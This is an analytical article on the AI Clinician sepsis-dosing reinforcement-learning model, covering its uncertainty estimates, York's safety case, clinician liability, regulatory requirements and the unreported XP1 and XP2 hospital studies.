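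When a patient is likely to die, the formula can favor the worse dose. With λ at 0.5, a dose with a 10% chance of survival has an average of −80 and a chance term of 60, which gives a score of −110. A dose that is certain to kill the patient has an average of −100 and a chance term of zero, so it scores −100 and the cautious program would choose it. At this λ, such reversals occur only when both doses have survival rates below 20%, but a hospital would particularly want the program to be careful with those patients.

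UA-DQN tends to try actions it has little data on, which is the opposite of what a safety engineer would want. It scores each action, adds a random amount that tends to be larger for actions it has less data on, and picks the highest total. This is sensible in a game, where it can learn from each attempt. Suppose a common dose scores 70 points, give or take 2, and a rare one scores 62, give or take 15. If the random draw uses the full spread, the program picks the rare dose about three times in ten, despite its lower score.

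A program learning from old records gains no new knowledge about patients this way. Subtracting the uncertainty would be safer. Even if the rare dose looked better at 78 points, subtracting 15 would leave it at 63, and the common dose, still at 68, would be chosen. The conservative Q-learning that other researchers applied to sepsis in 2025 has a similar effect.

Festor and colleagues proposed showing both estimates to the doctor, so caution would depend on how the doctor reacted. They sketched a screen with a confidence score, based on lack of data, and a forecast of how variable the patient's outcome might be. They did not report any sepsis dose that changed because of either estimate. They also suggested that clinicians could concentrate on the most uncertain patients and leave the rest "under the care" of the AI. That is a level 3 arrangement, and it requires the confidence score to be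 accurate.

### The test on 752 patient states

Before the sepsis data, the team tried the method in two grids where they knew the correct answer. In a seven-by-seven grid with no randomness, the team removed nearly all the agent's experience of the central square, and the method correctly flagged that square for lack of data. In the other grid, wind blew with 20% probability and could push the agent off a cliff. Uncertainty from chance was highest far from the goal, where the wind had the most opportunities to cause a fall.

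The sepsis model had 25 actions and 752 states, presumably the AI Clinician's 750 groups plus two end states. The two kinds of uncertainty varied differently across these states. Most states with many visits had little uncertainty from lack of data, and only rarely visited states had high values. Festor and colleagues took this as support for the method, which should produce this pattern if it works.

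It is less clear whether the visit counts come from real or simulated patients. The article's text refers to visits in the patient records, but the plot's caption describes simulated stays under the learned policy. A simulation can repeat a transition thousands of times even if only six real patients ever made it. If the program learned from such simulations, its confidence might reflect that repetition more than the evidence from patients.

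The plot also compares states, although the danger often lies in a particular dose. For example, doctors had given the large dose that Ji and colleagues questioned only six times in a state with 632 visits. The method produces a separate estimate for every dose, so it could have flagged this one. To find out, the team would have had to plot uncertainty against how often doctors gave each dose in each state.

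### Errors that more data won't reveal

Neither kind of uncertainty includes errors caused by what the records leave out, a common reason for wrong advice. If a program learned from the many untreated patients in scenario A that no treatment was best, its confidence would be high because it had plenty of data. Even a perfect measure of where data are scarce would not detect the error.

The safety penalties and the uncertainty estimates have opposite strengths. The penalties apply to common mistakes but not to rare doses outside the four scenarios, so combining the two would make sense. But the published retraining used the penalties without the uncertainty estimates, and the University of York's list of papers from the project has one on each subject and none whose title covers both.

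The team had 18,929 unsafe recommendations from the retrained AI Clinician and a way to estimate uncertainty for each dose, so it could have compared the two without building a combined program. If most of the unsafe recommendations had been among the least certain, a level 3 system might have called for help in time. The confidence score would have been nearly useless as a safeguard against them if they had been spread evenly across levels of certainty. I suspect the score would do poorly on scenario A.

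Later work has not tested the proposed screen either. The Imperial simulation showed doctors four explanations of the advice, none of them a confidence score, so it did not test whether doctors would be more careful with uncertain advice. Outside the Imperial group, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also took uncertainty into account in controlling sepsis treatment.

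The AI Clinician assigns a patient unlike anyone in the records to the nearest of its groups and gives her that group's confidence estimate, however poorly she fits. A model without groups, like York's, could in principle detect that she is unusual, but this depends on the type of network. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is not about sepsis, notes that a common type, the ReLU network, can give arbitrary uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs. It describes two alternatives whose uncertainty is guaranteed in theory to rise far from the training data, though one of them can't separate chance from ignorance. That limitation would be tolerable in a level 3 system, which mainly has to determine when to call a doctor. An arbitrary estimate would be much worse, because it could be low for the sickest patients, and the York model's original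 developers had already warned that they had too few data on those patients.

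## The safety case and what regulators would need

In 2021, Jia and colleagues combined their hazard analysis, test counts and retraining results into a safety case, so that a regulator could judge whether the York model was acceptable for use. A safety case for the AI Clinician could use the same structure but would need new evidence for every claim about the model.

### The argument as a tree

The team drew the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out an argument as a tree. Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle and branches into smaller goals that should together establish it. A rhombus gives the reasoning behind a split if it isn't obvious. Circles at the bottom refer to the evidence, and a diamond marks a goal that still needs an argument.

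| Goal | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The risk of delivering fluid and vasopressor in sepsis treatment is controlled | G1 and G2 |
| G1 | The risk from vasopressor is controlled | G3 and G4 |
| G2 | The risk from fluid is controlled | Undeveloped |
| G3 | The hazard of a sudden change in vasopressor dose is controlled | G5 |
| G4 | The other vasopressor hazards are controlled | Undeveloped |
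| G5 | The barriers against a sudden change are diverse and effective | G6 to G11, one for each barrier |

Jia and colleagues chose the word "controlled" because the risk of treating sepsis depends heavily on the individual patient and nobody can eliminate it. But they did not define how low the risk must be to count as controlled, so two reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether G0 is met.

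The developed part of the tree covers one of six vasopressor hazards and none of the fluid hazards. If fluids have about as many hazards as vasopressors, the team argued about a twelfth of the full case. They were open about this, and diamonds in the tree mark the gaps. The published tree is a worked example of the method, and a hospital could not rely on it as a finished safety case.

The gaps also weaken G3, the part the team developed. Retraining made the York model recommend vasopressor less often, and some patients who no longer get a recommendation may need the drug. That hazard, "no vasopressor", is also on York's list but falls under G4. A reviewer therefore can't tell from G3 alone whether retraining made the model safer overall.

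### Six barriers and their evidence

| Goal | Barrier | Evidence the article cites |
|---|---|---|
| G6 | Clinicians and their training | None in the main text |
| G7 | Evaluation | Counts of patients with a dose jump under doctors and both versions of the model |
| G8 | Model design | Descriptions of the features, reward, cost function and tuning |
| G9 | Data preparation | The selection of patients and the correction of outlying values |
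| G10 | Interpretability | A ranking of the features that most influence the model |
| G11 | Infusion pump | None in the main text |

G6 and G11 existed before the model did, which may be why the team said so little about them. But the model changes what G6 has to achieve, because doctors who have always managed their own doses safely may still fail to stop a program's bad advice. In the later Imperial simulation, which provides the most relevant evidence for G6, doctors let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

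The model design branch shows how the argument works at the lowest level. G8, the claim that the design meets its requirements, splits into four goals. One of these, G12, is that the patient features are sufficient to control sudden changes in the recommended dose. Below it is G16, the more specific claim that the team added a feature for the change in dose. The evidence is the team's description of the retrained model.

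That description is good evidence for G16 because it shows that the feature exists, but it is poor evidence for G12, which is about whether the features work. The team never tested the feature without the penalty, so the fall in dose jumps can't support the step from G16 to G12.

One could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter which change worked, as long as the finished model makes few dose jumps. The safety case then depends almost entirely on G7, the evaluation of that model. G8 and G9 describe how the team built the model, which adds only a little confidence if it passes the evaluation and can't make up for a failure. But the requirement on dose jumps (R0) has no numerical limit, so G7 has no clear pass mark.

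The six barriers therefore provide less protection than their number suggests. Only the doctor, the pump and perhaps the explanation can stop a bad dose once the model has recommended it. The pump can stop a wrong dose that a doctor has approved only if someone has programmed it with a limit.

### Who answers for a bad dose

In York's workflow, a doctor makes the final decision. Jia and colleagues wrote that this helps keep an accountable doctor in charge, and they cited *Artificial intelligence in health care* in support. But in that paper, Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and the philosopher Zoe Porter argue that the doctor's final decision is "only half of the picture".

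Its argument starts from two conditions for moral responsibility that many philosophers accept and that go back to Aristotle. A person must have had control over the action (the control condition) and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough (the epistemic condition). Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless the failure came from recklessness or negligence.

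A doctor who uses the AI Clinician controls whether the patient gets the recommended dose, but not how the program interprets the patient's readings, and she usually can't find out why it chose that dose. Habli, Lawton and Porter conclude that handing the interpretation to the program weakens both conditions, control and understanding, even though the doctor still makes the decision.

They give two examples. The records don't capture all the fluid a patient loses, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. And a doctor might ignore a blood result that looks like a laboratory error, while the program treats it as accurate. In both examples the doctor has knowledge that the program lacks, which is a better argument for leaving the decision to her than for excusing her. The argument for excusing her is much stronger when nothing at the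 bedside reveals the mistake, as when a program recommends a moderately large dose because six earlier patients happened to do well on it.

The engineers are in a similar position. Nobody can write a full specification of good sepsis treatment, so the engineers can't check that the program does what doctors intend in every situation. They have trouble both estimating the risk (the epistemic condition) and reducing it (the control condition). Since nobody involved fully meets these traditional conditions, the paper proposes including developers and safety engineers when judging who is accountable. It doesn't say how to divide the responsibility among them.

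The paper also describes a dilemma. If a doctor takes the time to work out her own dose, the program adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding. York's workflow deliberately has the doctor work out her own dose.

The dilemma seems too stark, because a second opinion can be valuable to a doctor who has already formed her own. Breast screening uses two readers for this reason. But sepsis has no agreed right dose, so when the opinions differ, the doctor has to choose between her own judgement and advice she can't check.

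### How the liability reaches the doctor

Habli, Lawton and Porter left the law aside. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote in 2024 with colleagues including Jia and the legal scholar Phillip Morgan, addresses it. They warn that doctors could absorb unwanted liability the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

Suppose a patient in England has a stroke after a doctor follows a program's recommendation to give an excessive dose. Under the law as described in 2024, the patient can sue for negligence. If the court finds the doctor at fault, the hospital is also liable as the doctor's employer and will usually pay. This is the easiest claim to bring, because it needs less evidence than the alternatives and a hospital can afford the damages.

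A claim against the software company is much harder. The patient would have to identify a defect in a program whose workings even its makers may not understand. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software and appears not to cover a program supplied without hardware. Its test for a defect applies to the product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count. It also gives producers a defence based on the state of knowledge at the time. The doctor could ask the company to contribute to the damages, but she would face the same problems of proof, and the company's contract may rule out a contribution.

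NHS England's guidance adds to the pressure by requiring a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warning that she may be legally accountable for it.

The paper reports no case in which a court held a doctor liable for following an AI's advice, so this risk is a plausible prediction from existing law. Some of its causes can be fixed. The paper recommends that Britain consider reforms like those the European Union was then proposing. The EU adopted them later in 2024, and its new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from December 2026.

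*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that liability matters even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally, and a company that never faces liability has no incentive to make its program better than sales require.

The paper also considers a stronger reply, that the clinician is rightly the final decision-maker and should bear ultimate responsibility. This view has much to support it. The doctor is the only person in the chain who has examined the patient, she can refuse the advice, and the patient's family can ask her to explain what she did. Doctors also routinely act on laboratory tests whose chemistry they couldn't describe.

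A doctor doesn't need to know how a lactate test works because the laboratory can tell her how often it is wrong and in which patients. No one can yet tell her that about the AI Clinician's doses. Holding her responsible for them would be fairer if the hospital gave her that information and enough time to use it. Until then, holding her accountable ensures that someone has to answer for the dose but does much less to make it safe.

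Lawton and colleagues suggest that the program could predict the effect of each treatment option instead of recommending one, and the doctor could weigh the predictions with the patient. This would suit diabetes, their main example, better than septic shock, where many patients are sedated and decisions are urgent. The AI Clinician would also have to display predicted survival for several doses, and its survival estimates are among its least reliable features.

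### What approval would require

Two English standards call for a safety case before a hospital uses health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation deploying it. The maker of the AI Clinician would have to argue that the product is acceptably safe, and each hospital would have to argue the same for its own wards, with its own staff, pumps and records system. Jia and colleagues described these requirements in 2021, so a developer would need to check whether either standard has since been revised.

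York's tree has the right form for these standards, but Jia and colleagues pointed out that the standards assume conventionally written software. In an ordinary pump program, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "never exceed the maximum rate" to particular lines of code. A learned policy has no such lines, so the evidence has to come from tests on data, and the standards gave little guidance on how much testing is enough. In 2020, England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, had similarly asked for more assurance about the clinical side of learned algorithms and more clarity on how hospitals should introduce them.

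Medical-device law is separate, and how it applies depends on what the maker claims the software is for. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was already rewriting its rules for software and AI when Laher and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022. Lawton and colleagues noted in 2024 that a product was cheaper and quicker to bring to market if its maker presented it as clinical support rather than diagnosis. This gives makers a reason to stress that the doctor decides, even if she lacks the time or information to do so.

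Classification under the European Union's 2017 device regulation depends more on the possible harm. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, the second-lowest of four classes. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Since a wrong vasopressor dose can kill, the AI Clinician would probably belong in class III, even though it only gives advice.

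The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need outside review, including risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for medical devices in August 2027, but the EU amended the timetable in July 2026.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The AI Clinician would probably not meet this condition, because its basis for recommending a dose is that the dose had the highest Q-value among 25 options in one of 750 groups, and no doctor can check that against her medical knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would therefore probably treat the program as a device.

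American regulators have also had to decide how to handle changes to a learned program after approval. In 2019 the FDA suggested agreeing on a procedure for changes in advance, and since the end of 2022 the law has allowed it to approve such a plan along with the device. This matters for the AI Clinician because the Imperial team intended to retrain it on British patients, according to an application for hospital data published by HDR UK. A retrained program can give different advice, so the team would have to repeat the counts of unsafe recommendations from the Boston records before using them in a safety case for the retrained version.

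Approval would not settle whether intensive-care doctors should use the program. In a position statement on medical AI, Britain's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine asks for models that robust evaluation has shown to be safe and effective, and it supports research to provide that evaluation.

### York's methods since 2021

AMLAS is meant to fill part of this gap by specifying what evidence developers should collect at each stage. After consulting their two manufacturers, Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was useful in healthcare but needed extra guidance.

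Some of the gaps the reviewers found in AMLAS would affect the AI Clinician. AMLAS did not state clearly enough when clinicians should take part. The reviewers also could not settle which of its data criteria should cover "drift", the gradual change in patients and practice that makes old data misleading. Drift matters in sepsis because treatment has been moving away from large volumes of fluid towards earlier vasopressors. One manufacturer also warned that engineers who want to deploy their models may see safety as extra work.

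By 2025, York researchers including Habli and Jia had expanded their work, proposing safety cases for whole AI systems. These would also address ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, with AMLAS covering the learned component.

Habli, Lawton and Porter had already argued in 2020 that a safety case should be "dynamic", meaning that the hospital keeps updating it while the system is in use. A fixed case goes out of date partly because the program changes how doctors work. If they come to rely on its advice, the assumption that they check every dose may be true in the first month but false a year later. Jia and colleagues agreed, and suggested testing statistically whether sepsis deaths change after the model is introduced. That is worth doing, but deaths have many causes and a change in them takes time to detect. Counting the unsafe recommendations that doctors accepted would reveal a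 problem much sooner.

### Has it reached the bedside?

No evidence has emerged that the AI Clinician has guided a real patient's care. Imperial planned two hospital studies, called XP1 and XP2, as steps towards a randomised trial.

| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four intensive-care units in two London NHS trusts | Four units in the same two trusts |
| Who would see the advice | Doctors not treating the patient | Doctors at the bedside |
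| Planned size | 15 participants | 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors |
| Planned dates | March 2022 to August 2024 | February to June 2023 |
| Last known update to the registry | October 2023 | February 2023 |

XP1 was a "shadow mode" study, in which the program makes recommendations that never reach the doctors in charge. An ethics committee gave it a favourable opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. According to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, experienced intensive-care doctors would choose doses before and after seeing the program's recommendations, and would rate each recommendation on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team would also record missing data, delays and crashes.

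This design corrects two weaknesses of the work on old records. It excludes patients who are not receiving full active treatment, such as those whose doctors have decided against vasopressors, so dying patients should not distort the results. It also asks doctors about the program's real advice instead of doses that researchers invented. But 15 participants are too few to measure how often the advice is unsafe. If all 15 were patients and each received 12 recommendations, only three or four of the 180 recommendations would be unsafe at the retrained program's rate in the Boston records.

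At least part of XP1 seems to have taken place. The entry for XP2, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, states that the investigators tested the program on batches of patient data with identifying details replaced and showed these to off-duty doctors. The AI Clinician has therefore apparently run silently on data from British hospitals. Running it in batches is a weaker test than running it continuously beside the doctors on duty. The entry dates from early 2023, when XP1 still had more than a year left.

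The XP2 study was to put the program on dedicated bedside computers. Syfrah (2023) lists its questions for doctors, including whether they would change their prescription because of the advice and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose. The study may never have started. The copy of the registry entry in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, gives its status as "unknown", which the registry uses for studies that have passed their planned end without a recent update.

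Web searches found no published results from either study and no sign that the randomised trial has begun. Results may exist somewhere less visible, but a hospital considering the program today would have none to examine.

The main funding for this stage was an award from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) called "Validation of a machine learning tool for optimal sepsis treatment". It supported the team's published simulation with 38 doctors. The award was also meant to pay for the hospital validation, but the outcome of that work remains unknown.

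Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025) describes a newer Imperial model for children that has the same name as the adult system. The researchers were training it on more than 56,000 British and American records. It is a different program, so its progress is not evidence that the 2018 adult system is in use.

A randomised trial of the adult system would have to be very large. In the XP1 registry entry, the team estimated that the program could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms. About 20% of these patients die within 90 days, so the trial would have to detect a fall from 20% to 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for significance, the number of patients in each group is:

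n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82] / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

That makes about 12,000 patients in all, assuming doctors follow the advice closely enough to produce the full benefit. In the simulation, they changed their doses in fewer than half of the trials. If partial use halved the benefit, the trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group. Even a trial that large could show fewer deaths overall while missing a small number caused by overdoses, so the investigators would also have to review each unsafe recommendation that a doctor accepted.
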